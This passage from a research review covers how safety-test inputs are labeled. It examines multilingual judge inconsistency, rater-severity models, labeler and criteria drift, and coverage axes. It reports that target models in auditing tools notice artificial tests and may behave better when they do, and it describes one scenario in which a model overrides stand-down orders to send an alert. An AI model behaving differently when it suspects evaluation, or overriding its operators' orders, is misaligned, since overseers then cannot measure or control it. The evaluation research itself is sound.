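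Llama Guard labeled more of the violent requests safe in Hindi (38%) than in English (29%), the opposite of its shift on the other topic. The difference is only about six requests, but if it is real, a single correction for Hindi would improve the labels on one topic and worsen them on the other.

The same six models then judged GPT-4o mini's responses to the requests, answering six yes-or-no questions about each. The table shows how consistently each judge answered across the six language versions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Each range runs from the least to the most consistent judge.

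| Question about the response | Decisions and advice | Violence and related topics |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.00 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.88 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.20 to 0.77 | 0.42 to 1.00 |
| Is it safe? | 0.09 to 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.80 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.09 to 0.75 | 0.02 to 0.80 |

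Some of the values are low because one answer was rare. Almost no responses to requests for advice were refusals, so two judges scored 0.00 on the refusal question despite giving the same answer 99.9% of the time. Still, the judges were generally more consistent on questions they could answer from visible signs in the text, such as whether a response gives reasons, than on questions that call for interpretation. If labelers behave like these judges, "mentions a deadline" will keep its meaning across languages better than "manipulative".

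The judges also disagreed about safety. On decisions and advice, alpha between judges was slightly below zero in every language, so they agreed no more than chance. On violence, alpha ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. Much of the disagreement about advice came from Claude Haiku, which called most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice in a regulated field. The written instructions listed advice in regulated domains as an example of unsafe content, so Claude Haiku may have followed the definition more closely than the other judges did.

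When labels differ between languages, the English one isn't necessarily correct. In one case, GPT-4o mini predicted a woman's credit score in a single sentence without any warning. Gemini labeled the English response safe and its Hindi translation unsafe, and a human annotator agreed with the Hindi label.

Some of the inconsistency may have other causes. Machine translation may have changed the meaning, and the judges ran at their default settings, which allow enough randomness that a model can label the same text differently on a second reading. The researchers also tested ten English rewrites of each response to a request for decisions or advice, but one of the ten cut the response to a sentence or two, so a judge that no longer found an explanation in it may have been right.

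### Do lower-resource languages get higher scores?

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, avoided the translation problem by using responses that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages. Four chat models rated the responses from 1 to 5, and four reward models, which developers use to score responses during training, scored them on a continuous scale.

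Identical content got different scores in different languages. The chat models' averages differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and amount of text. Models also gave higher scores when they were less certain about the text, but language still predicted the scores after the researchers controlled for uncertainty.

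Within each language, most judges picked the better of two responses more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers applied one cutoff to all languages, the share of accepted responses differed by up to 43 points. One reward model accepted 23% of responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Much like the labeler in the threshold example, these judges ranked responses well within each language, but their boundary fell in different places. The cutoff was the median score, where a shift changes the result for the most responses. With a cutoff that few responses reach, the gap would probably be smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion.

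Giving each language its own offset corrects for a difference in intercepts, and doing so removed 61% of the gap in acceptance rates. The rest remained partly because the spread of scores also differed by language, and partly because changing the language affected some responses more than others. To use offsets, testers must also know the language of each input. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi text in English, a language detector classified 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the English cutoff to the mixed prompts raised acceptance from 50% to 75%.

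Llama Guard called fewer requests for advice safe in Hindi than in English, so testers can't assume that a labeler will be as lenient in lower-resource languages. The direction of the difference can also depend on the task. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that when judges compared an English answer with one in another language, most preferred the English answer, whether or not it was correct.

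In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support conversations from the same specifications in three related languages, Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, and had GPT-5 mini rate them. The models' rankings on grammar, readability and fluency stayed much the same across languages. For coherence, the researchers report a rank correlation of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, and conclude that coherence judgments don't transfer.

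The coherence result conflicts with the paper's own average coherence scores, which put the six models in nearly the same order in all three languages and would give correlations of about 0.8. The result is doubtful unless Chung and Freienthal calculated the correlations from something other than these averages.

In a more direct test of labeling, the researchers had GPT-5 mini infer the settings behind each conversation from the finished text, then compared its answers with the assigned labels. For conversations by GPT-4.1 mini, average accuracy was 62% in Estonian, 34% in Finnish and 36% in Hungarian. For those by Claude Sonnet 4, it was 45%, 36% and 75%. The models wrote the conversations separately in each language, so low accuracy could mean that the writer ignored the settings or that the labeler misread the text. Other judge models did about equally well in Finnish, which led the researchers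 to suspect that the labels were ambiguous.

Results in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) seem more encouraging for lower-resource languages. In this benchmark, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three judge models rate how much of the meaning survived. On 300 round trips, the judges' average rating correlated with the average rating of three professional linguists at 0.80 for high-resource languages, 0.77 for a middle group and 0.78 for low-resource languages such as Tigrinya.

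This doesn't contradict the other studies, because the judges compared two English sentences and never saw the Tigrinya. A test can avoid the language problem this way. Although the correlations were similar, the offsets differed. On a five-point scale, the judges scored 0.29 points below the linguists for high-resource languages and 0.35 below for the middle group, but level with them for low-resource languages. The sampling may have contributed to this, because the researchers drew equally from every band of judge scores. Translations through high-resource languages usually score well, so the low scores in that group may include more judge errors.

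Developers could copy the approach by translating every input into English before labeling it, but the translation might lose what the label is meant to detect. In Burkert and colleagues' harder test set, translation preserved the least meaning when a text relied on implication or unstated context, as threats and flattery often do. On a scale from 0 to 1, translations through well-resourced European languages averaged about 0.85, and those through the languages with the least text on the web averaged less than 0.35.

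Checking labels against English translations can make validation look more complete than it is. For *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, a model sorted questions into four regional categories. Two people then relabeled 100 questions from English translations, and the model's average kappa with them was 0.73. The sample contained at most one question per language in each category, so no language had more than four. This is reasonable evidence for the labels overall, but four questions are far too few to show whether the model labels a particular language badly.

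### Separating the input from the labeler

When one labeler calls 13% of requests benign and another calls 81% benign, testers need a way to separate the labelers' habits from the properties of the requests. The many-facet Rasch model does this by placing both on a common scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version equivalent to

$$\log \frac{P_j(k)}{P_j(k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_i - \tau_k$$

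The left side is the log odds that labeler *j* gives input *n* the answer *k*, rather than the next lower answer, to question *i*. On the right, θ<sub>n</sub> is how much of the property the input has, and δ<sub>i</sub> is how much of it an input needs before a high answer to the question becomes likely. α<sub>j</sub>, which was the intercept in the factor model, is now the labeler's severity, and a more severe labeler is less likely to choose a higher answer. The threshold τ<sub>k</sub> is the difficulty of moving up to answer *k* from the answer below it.

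For example, consider a yes-or-no question about high pressure, with δ and τ both 0, and a scenario with θ = 1. For a labeler with a severity of −0.5, the log odds of a yes are 1.5, so the labeler answers yes 82% of the time. For a labeler with a severity of 1.5, the log odds are −0.5, and the rate falls to 38%. In the model, this difference comes entirely from the labelers, and the scenario's θ is the same for both.

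This works because subtracting one labeler's equation from another's, for the same input and question, cancels everything except severity:

$$\log \frac{P_1(k)}{P_1(k-1)} - \log \frac{P_2(k)}{P_2(k-1)} = \alpha_2 - \alpha_1$$

Every input that both labelers read helps testers estimate how the labelers differ, whether it contains a little pressure or a lot. Testers can then put all the inputs on one scale, including those that only one labeler read.

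The cancellation relies on the model's assumption that one labeler is stricter than another by the same amount on every input, question, topic and language. The labels from Vishnubhotla's team suggest that real labelers can violate this assumption. Gemini and Gemma called nearly the same share of requests malicious, but Gemini called 45% benign and Gemma only 13%, so a single severity for each labeler can't describe the difference. Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat such misfit as information about the labelers or the questions rather than changing the model until it fits.

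Sachdeva and Boudol studied nine models that labeled social media comments, using ten questions that ranged from disrespect to calls for genocide. They placed the models on a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people, and all nine flagged comments more readily than the median person did. To test whether each model was equally severe across the groups that comments targeted, the researchers added a separate term for each combination of model and group. Of the 126 terms, 82 differed significantly from zero, whereas chance would produce about 13 even at a lenient 10% significance level.

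All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. With nearly 6,000 comments, even small differences can be statistically significant. The scale also came from human ratings, so some of the differences may reflect human biases that the models don't share.

Severity also varied by question. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but were generally stricter about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly stricter: their odds of giving a higher answer fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. An estimate of severity therefore applies to a particular combination of labeler and prompt.

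The models' thresholds were also out of order for dehumanization, violence and genocide. Each step up the scale should be harder to reach than the last, so that "strongly agree" requires more than "agree". When thresholds are out of order, at least one middle answer is never the most likely one, however much of the property the input has. On a pressure axis, a level such as "moderate" could then look nearly empty even if the suite contained every degree of pressure. Checking agreement wouldn't catch this, since the models agreed on the violence question with an alpha of 0.76.

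Searches of papers since mid-2025 found no formal invariance test of a model that labels safety-test inputs. Sachdeva and Boudol's study comes closest, but the comments it used were mostly in English, and none was a test input.

Even after testers adjust for raters' severity, models and people may find different inputs difficult. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and by 17 open LLMs with at most 14 billion parameters, then measured how far each summary's ratings were from the fitted values. Between the three human experts and the seven largest LLMs, estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the deviations correlated at only 0.09. Across all eight people and 17 LLMs, the LLMs had more trouble than the people rating consistency and less trouble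 rating coherence.

Nakamura and colleagues' models struggled with the same political texts as human coders. But Cong and colleagues' result means that testers can't assume such a match when they send people only the inputs on which models disagree.

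## How do labels drift, and what has drift done to real test suites?

A test suite that developers keep for years has to stay comparable over time. Labeling drift, a change over time in what a label captures, can undermine this. Suppose a developer reports 70% coverage one year and 85% the next. New inputs may have filled more cells, but the figure could also rise because a new version of the labeler draws the boundaries between labels differently, because the developer rewrote the definitions, or because the inputs no longer match their assigned labels. All three have happened in real evaluations, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

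### A labeler that changed under a benchmark

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentences for testing whether language models produce toxic text. Gehman and colleagues built it in 2020 from sentences on web pages, which they labeled automatically with the Perspective API. This free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw rates text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, split each sentence in two and scored both halves. The first half became a prompt, which counted as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

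To run the test, researchers have a model continue each prompt and then score the continuation with Perspective. They report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and those labels also came from Perspective.

In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent the same texts through the service again (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

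| Toxicity band | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

If a band needed 20,000 sentences to count as covered, coverage would have fallen from four bands to two even though no one had edited the sentences. The number of prompts labeled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and 232 gained it. Perspective's scores for other properties drifted by different amounts. Threat scores moved about four times as far as flirtation scores, so a correction for one property wouldn't have fitted another.

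The new labels may well have been better. Jigsaw retrained the model to fix weaknesses and biases, and people's views of what counts as toxic also change. Rescoring shows that the labels changed, but human readers would have to judge which set was more accurate.

The change also affected models' measured toxicity. Researchers commonly scored new continuations with the current service but sorted the prompts by their 2020 labels. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated the prompt labels too, measured toxicity rose, especially on toxic prompts.

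Relabeling inputs can raise the failure rate on both toxic and non-toxic prompts even when the model's behavior hasn't changed. Suppose a model produces toxic continuations for 80% of 10,000 severe prompts, 40% of 10,000 borderline prompts and 10% of 80,000 mild prompts. If the labeler counts severe and borderline prompts as toxic, the failure rate is 60% on toxic prompts and 10% on the rest. If a new version counts only severe prompts as toxic, the two rates rise to 80% and about 13%, while the overall rate stays at 20%.

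Rankings also changed on HELM, a public benchmark that keeps adding models. HELM used 1,000 of the prompts and scored each model's continuations when the model was added, so older entries had scores from older versions of Perspective. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 of them, which led to 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models were little affected, and the most recent entries kept their scores, as expected.

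Researchers will soon be unable to repeat this exercise. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users migrate. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models. After the shutdown, researchers can't check the scores published in earlier papers or add new models to the old toxicity rankings, because nothing else scores text in quite the same way.

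Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare future classifiers against a fixed set of scores. But they can't use the archive to score new texts or recover the labels that earlier versions of Perspective would have given. Jigsaw retrained the model without offering numbered versions that users could return to, and it announced only some of the updates.

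### New versions of general-purpose models

Most labelers today are general-purpose language models, and their makers replace them often. Sunkavalli measured how much such replacements affect essay grading. The study used twelve models from four providers, including five pairs of an older and a newer version. Each model graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national high school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

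| Change of version | Shift in average score | Agreement with human scores (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts were too large to be chance. Their direction was unpredictable even within one model family, since Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its average score fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation even though its students wrote equally well. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in the platform's software may have contributed.

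Updates changed agreement with human graders in four of the five cases, and the Llama result was inconclusive. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would shift the average but leave agreement intact. Falling agreement can therefore alert testers to an update, but it doesn't tell them whether the new version is stricter or more lenient. Contrary to another prediction, correcting for each model's severity did not reliably change which models agreed best with humans, although the test could only detect reversals of more than about 0.11 in weighted kappa. Grading each essay several times made the scores more stable but didn't fix their errors, so averaging repeated runs does not protect against drift.

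Some updates to a judge model have no detectable effect on its accuracy. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model to judge pairs of responses. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between neighboring releases, and none of nine tests showed a significant change.

This is compatible with the essay results, because a judge that picks the better of two responses can become stricter about both without changing its choice. Two equally accurate versions of a judge can also give different verdicts. If the new version corrects 20 old mistakes and makes 20 new ones, 40 verdicts change. With a labeler, 40 inputs could move to other cells.

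### Definitions that change as people read

A label's definition can change even when the model stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues point out that users of open classifiers such as Llama Guard write the definition of harm into the prompt, and that these users track prompt versions no more carefully than providers tracked model versions.

A definition can also change in someone's mind before anyone edits the prompt. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a model that extracts names from tweets. The participants graded some of the model's outputs as good or bad, and a tool used their grades to choose among candidate checks. Grading required criteria but also changed them, an effect the researchers call criteria drift.

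Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite no longer thinking it was bad.

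Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the model's outputs. The evidence for this is limited, since sessions lasted about an hour and most participants did the process only once. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that criteria changed when people reviewed outputs, and raised the question of whether people were discovering what they really wanted or fitting their criteria to the examples in front of them. Language models that wrote criteria showed a similar tendency.

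Both studies concern the grading of outputs, but input labels could easily drift in the same way. A tester labeling prompts for "appeal to authority" might decide after the first hundred that a nurse asking about a dose doesn't count. Unless the tester goes back and rereads the first hundred with the new rule in mind, their labels will follow a different rule from the rest. The tester also has to try the new rule on prompts that had no part in the change, to find out whether it only suits the prompts that inspired it.

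Testers can't predict from the size of an edit how much a model's labels will change. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), small changes in wording, context or choice of model shifted text-labeling results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Sunkavalli's graders also became stricter or more lenient, by up to 0.8 standard deviations on the same essays, when they gave one overall score instead of five separate ones.

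Completely changing a criterion's meaning can also have little effect on verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for 1,000 medical conversations and kept the responses the same. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed every verdict, but only 17% were reversed for responses written by a Gemma model and 32% for those by a Llama model. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand.

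A rewritten definition can also make models more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model rewrote the parts of a scoring guide that five judge models disagreed on most. The judges then agreed more often with each other, but no more often with humans. Nakamura's team had more success when people rewrote a definition, and agreement rose among the human coders and several of the models. A developer who revises a definition therefore needs new human labels.

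### Inputs that move away from their labels

An input can also change while its label stays the same. Assigned labels are particularly at risk because nobody rereads the finished input to check whether the label still fits.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They worked with Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which one model tests another. The auditor model starts from a short seed instruction, for example to play a user in a manic episode and see whether the target model supports the user's destructive plans. The auditor then writes the system prompt, the user's messages and the results of any tools the target calls. The seed instruction defines what the audit tests, much like an assigned label.

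Target models often notice that such scenarios are artificial, and they may behave better when they do. To make the audits more realistic, the researchers had the auditor draft four versions of each action. Another copy of the target model criticized each draft, and the auditor revised it twice. The copy then picked the action that looked most like real use. To measure realism, the researchers showed the target model an audit and a record of real use and asked which looked more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 26% of the time, up from 10%, and the gains were smaller for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

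The more realistic audits followed their seed instructions less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence in audits of GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73, with smaller declines for the other three targets. To find the cause, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time on ten seeds. Adherence recovered only when Opus was the critic. GPT-5.5 mentioned the seed's specific goal in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus, so GPT-5.5's advice on realism more often steered the auditor away from the test.

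The audits also changed in properties that a safety suite might use as axes. For each of the three targets analyzed here, the realistic audits contained less pressure to act and less open harmful intent, and they built up to the critical moment more slowly. In one scenario, the target model monitors emissions at a power station. The original audit of GPT-5.5 included falsified reports to the regulator and orders to stand down, which the model overrode to send an alert. In the realistic version, the plant had not exceeded its permit limits, the manager was reachable and nobody ordered the model to stand down. GPT-5.5 sent one authorized alert and referred the remaining question to management. If the suite had labeled both versions "high pressure", the model would seem to have improved, even though the second test was easier.

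Checking whether each audit still follows its seed wouldn't have caught all of this. GPT-5.5's average score for concerning behavior fell by 0.43 points overall, and by 0.42 points on the 92 seeds where the realistic audit scored at least 8 out of 10 for adherence. An audit can follow its seed and still lose the pressure that made the original hard. Two of the audits where GPT-5.5's score dropped most drifted further, with the auditor filling all 30 turns with routine work and never reaching the test. Both would still count toward coverage if it were measured by assigned label.

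Longer runs had a similar effect. When the researchers let the auditor start over within one audit and gave it 235 turns instead of 30, adherence was 0.85 to 0.88 on the first attempt but about 0.43 to 0.52 from the fourth attempt on. Some later attempts were incomplete, and in others the auditor had begun to vary its approach. A developer who counts every attempt under the seed's label would include many that no longer test what the seed describes.

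### How far can testers trust a model to detect the change?

Judge models produced these adherence scores, and nobody checked them against human ratings. The researchers did validate their judges' scores for whether the target model openly suspected a test. One author rated 65 audit transcripts on this from 1 to 10, and the team compared several judge setups with those ratings.

| Judge | Properties scored per call | Rank correlation with the human | Average difference from the human |
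|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | One | 0.82 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | All, about forty | 0.76 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One | 0.70 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | All, about forty | 0.49 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | One | 0.25 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | All, about forty | 0.16 | −2.8 |

Averaging the one-property scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a correlation of 0.80 and the smallest typical error. Ahlqvist and colleagues used this average for both suspicion and adherence.

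The comparison probably makes the judges look better than they are. The author read the judges' scores and justifications while rating the transcripts, so the human ratings weren't independent, even though the judges' names were hidden. The comparison also included only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, so it can't show how often all the judges missed a suspicious target.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 came closer to the human ratings when they scored one property at a time. This fits Sunkavalli's finding that separate calls reduced the median halo correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 on 125 essays. The correlation fell for five of the six models tested. Sunkavalli ran this test after the registered study, so it is exploratory.

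But switching to separate calls can itself cause drift. Opus 5 scored the same transcripts almost a point higher on average when it rated one property per call. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the one-property scores by 1.2 points. Either change would have made target models look more suspicious of tests, even though the transcripts were identical.

### Pinning the labeler

The simplest defense is version pinning, which means recording the exact model, prompt and settings and using them every time. A model's name may not be enough to identify it. For instance, Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service, whose name ends in "latest". The record should also include the order of the levels in the prompt and the rule for turning scores into labels.

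Pinning a model works only while the provider keeps it available. During Sunkavalli's study, the hosting platform withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English essays. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone with a copy can keep running them. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, compared closed and open models on nine text-labeling tasks. Wherever a closed model did best, at least one open model did not differ from it by a statistically detectable amount. An open model is therefore a reasonable backup, but two models with equal accuracy can still put different inputs in the wrong cells, so testers would have to relabel the suite after switching.

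A pinned labeler's error rate can also rise as people invent new slurs and coded phrases, because a model from 2023 will interpret them as it would have in 2023. Pinning the labeler also doesn't stop a generator from writing milder scenarios under an old label.

### Relabeling an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of inputs that testers relabel periodically. Because the inputs don't change, a shift in their labels must come from the labeler, the prompt or random variation between runs. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend an anchor set for benchmarks like HELM. Whenever maintainers add a new model, they would rescore the fixed set and, if its scores had changed, rescore all the earlier models too.

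Sunkavalli tested how large such a set needs to be for essay scores. The method takes the difference between the old and new score for each of *m* essays and compares the average difference with its uncertainty:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference and *s<sub>d</sub>* is the standard deviation of the differences. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift in Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

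If the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, their average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 points, so a 19-point shift gives a *t* of only 1.7, below the usual cutoff of about 2.1. With 100 essays, the standard error is 5 points and *t* is 3.8.

Detecting drift takes more anchors for labels than for scores, because many small shifts don't change the label. If a new version moves 5% of inputs from "extreme" to "moderate" pressure and none the other way, there is a 36% chance that no label changes in a set of 20 anchors. Testers would need about 185 anchors to distinguish this shift from random variation nine times out of ten. The anchors should include inputs close to the boundaries between levels and enough examples of rare levels, since a random sample of the suite may contain few of either.

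Testers also have to compare the labels input by input, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. They can't use an English anchor set to detect that a new version has become stricter in Hindi.

Anchors with only model labels can show that something changed, but not whether the labels got better or worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a related danger that models checking other models stay consistent with each other while moving away from human judgment. Human labels on the anchors guard against this. With 100 human-scored essays for each version, Sunkavalli could remove almost all of the apparent 133-point decline between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

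However, correcting a grader's average doesn't fix its individual scores. At a cutoff of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed under the human scores but failed under the strictest of the cheaper graders. Correcting that grader's average reduced this share to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed even though they failed under the human scores, so about a quarter were still on the wrong side of the cutoff.

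### Relabeling the whole suite

Once an anchor set shows that the labeler has changed, testers can relabel every old input with the new version. The whole suite then has labels from the same source, which avoids the mixture that distorted RealToxicityPrompts. The developer also has to recalculate every coverage figure and every failure rate within a level, because earlier reports used the old labels. Relabeling is impossible if the developer kept only the labels and not the inputs, and it won't correct a mistake that the new version makes throughout the suite.

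Relabeling only the latest inputs can't show why a result changed, because the labeler and the inputs may have changed at the same time. Testers can separate the two causes by running the old and new labelers on both the old and new inputs. In this invented example, each entry is the share of inputs labeled "high pressure".

| | Last year's inputs | This year's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old labeler | 30% | 24% |
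| New labeler | 22% | 17% |

A developer who compared only the two published figures would report a fall from 30% to 17%. The columns show that the new labeler accounts for 7 or 8 points of that fall, since it gives lower figures for the same inputs. The rows show that the change in inputs accounts for 5 or 6 points, since both labelers give lower figures for pressure in this year's set. If the definition changed too, testers would need a third comparison, in which the same labeler applies the old and new wording to the same inputs.

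The top right entry is the easiest to lose. To get it, testers have to run the old labeler on the new inputs before the provider withdraws the model, so the two versions need to overlap for at least one round of testing.

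## Do the axes capture what makes a system fail?

A coverage claim can be almost worthless even if every label is correct. Suppose a developer sorts prompts by their first letter. A program can do this without error, and a suite with prompts for all 26 letters has 100% coverage, but nobody would expect the letters to help find failures. Risk category and attack style are far more plausible axes, but testers still have to find out whether they work any better.

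Correctly labeled axes can still have two problems. The grid may lack an axis or level that matters, which is a problem of content validity (how well a test represents everything it is meant to cover). The axes may also have little to do with where the system fails, which is a problem of predictive validity (how well a measure forecasts the outcome people care about). Testers can look for missing axes by comparing the grid with what they know about risks, but they have to run the tests to learn whether the axes predict failures.

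### What the grid leaves out

Coverage can't reveal a missing axis, because it counts only the cells the testers defined. Suppose 1,000 prompts fill all 100 cells of a grid of risk categories and attack styles, and every prompt is a single message. If the system resists single-message attacks but fails in long conversations, the developers will report full coverage and no failures. Adding an axis with the levels "one message" and "several messages" makes 200 cells, and the same prompts cover only half of them. More generally, if all inputs share one level of an omitted axis with *m* levels, adding that axis divides coverage by *m*.

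*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already understood the risks they test.

| What the benchmark tests | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, using predefined tests | 170 (81%) | Bias, tested with fixed templates |
| New forms of known risks | 33 (16%) | Automated searches for new jailbreaks |
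| Problems known from other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 (2%) | Poor performance on data unlike the training data |
| Risks nobody had anticipated | 2 (1%) | Herd behavior among several AI agents |

Rainbow Teaming shows the limit of the second row. Its categories are fixed, so it can find new examples of the listed risks but can't add a risk to the list.

The 81% is a share of benchmarks, not of risks, and a benchmark for one well-understood risk may measure that risk well. The imbalance matters most to developers who build their axes from existing benchmarks, since their axes will have the same gaps. They also can't count on finding those gaps listed, because only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) come with a statement of which risks they leave out.

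The axes often omit severity. Safety engineers usually describe a risk by its likelihood and its severity, but only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those justify their scale by citing research, industry standards or policies. A simple count of failures gives a rude reply the same weight as usable instructions for a weapon.

Weighting all cells equally causes a similar problem. Suppose two systems each fail on 10% of the prompts in one cell and on none elsewhere. If users make the kind of request in the first system's failing cell once in 1,000 conversations, and the kind in the second's once in 10,000, the first system will fail ten times as often in use. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often users make such requests, and found that systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk.

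Software testers know a version of the missing-axis problem. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) describes a short program that should average the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, round the result and convert it to binary. It should return −1 if *n* is greater than *m*, but the faulty version lacks this rule. Two ordinary tests run every line of the program, so code coverage is 100%. A third test, with *n* = 7 and *m* = 5, exposes the fault but doesn't raise code coverage, because the program has no line for the missing rule. Measuring coverage of the written requirements makes the gap obvious, since the first two tests cover only two of the three.

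That check works because someone wrote down everything the program should do. Safety testers have no such specification. The closest thing is usually a policy that lists prohibited uses, and that list may be incomplete.

### Axes from a policy or from data

Axes taken from a policy or a theory correspond to harms that the developer has committed to preventing, and they can include harms that have never occurred. But a policy may group together requests that a system treats very differently. Alternatively, a model can read a large collection of inputs and propose categories for them.

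*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) tested how closely categories proposed by language models match those built by experts. The study used data from seven software engineering papers that contained eight hand-built sets of categories. Two automated methods, each run with five language models, then built categories from the same data.

TnT-LLM, the more thorough of the two methods, scored 0.87 to 0.90 for recovering the experts' categories, and CLIMB scored 0.77 to 0.85. The measure favors long lists because it gives partial credit for similar names and doesn't penalize extra categories, and TnT-LLM tended to produce overly complex lists. When several models independently applied the generated categories to the data, they agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57 to 0.65 for TnT-LLM's categories and 0.49 to 0.59 for CLIMB's).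 Agreement tended to be lower for finer subdivisions.

Models rated CLIMB's categories about as good as the experts' when the distinctions followed visible cues in the data, but worse when they required technical inference. A method like this might easily separate prompts that use role play from those that use slang, but have trouble finding a category such as "manipulation".

Recovering the experts' categories is also an odd goal for someone worried about missing axes. A model gets no credit on this measure for finding an important category that the experts overlooked, even though that is the category a safety tester would most want to know about.

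Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for categories without a predefined list. They studied the steps models write when reasoning through a problem, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, rather than test inputs. For each sentence, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They then trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each sentence using a few features from a limited set. A language model read 200 example sentences for each feature, then named and described the feature.

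The researchers checked the names against labels written by humans. For one model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a human label. The categories were also stable. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder five times from different random starting points, an average of 93% of the features in one run had a close match in another.

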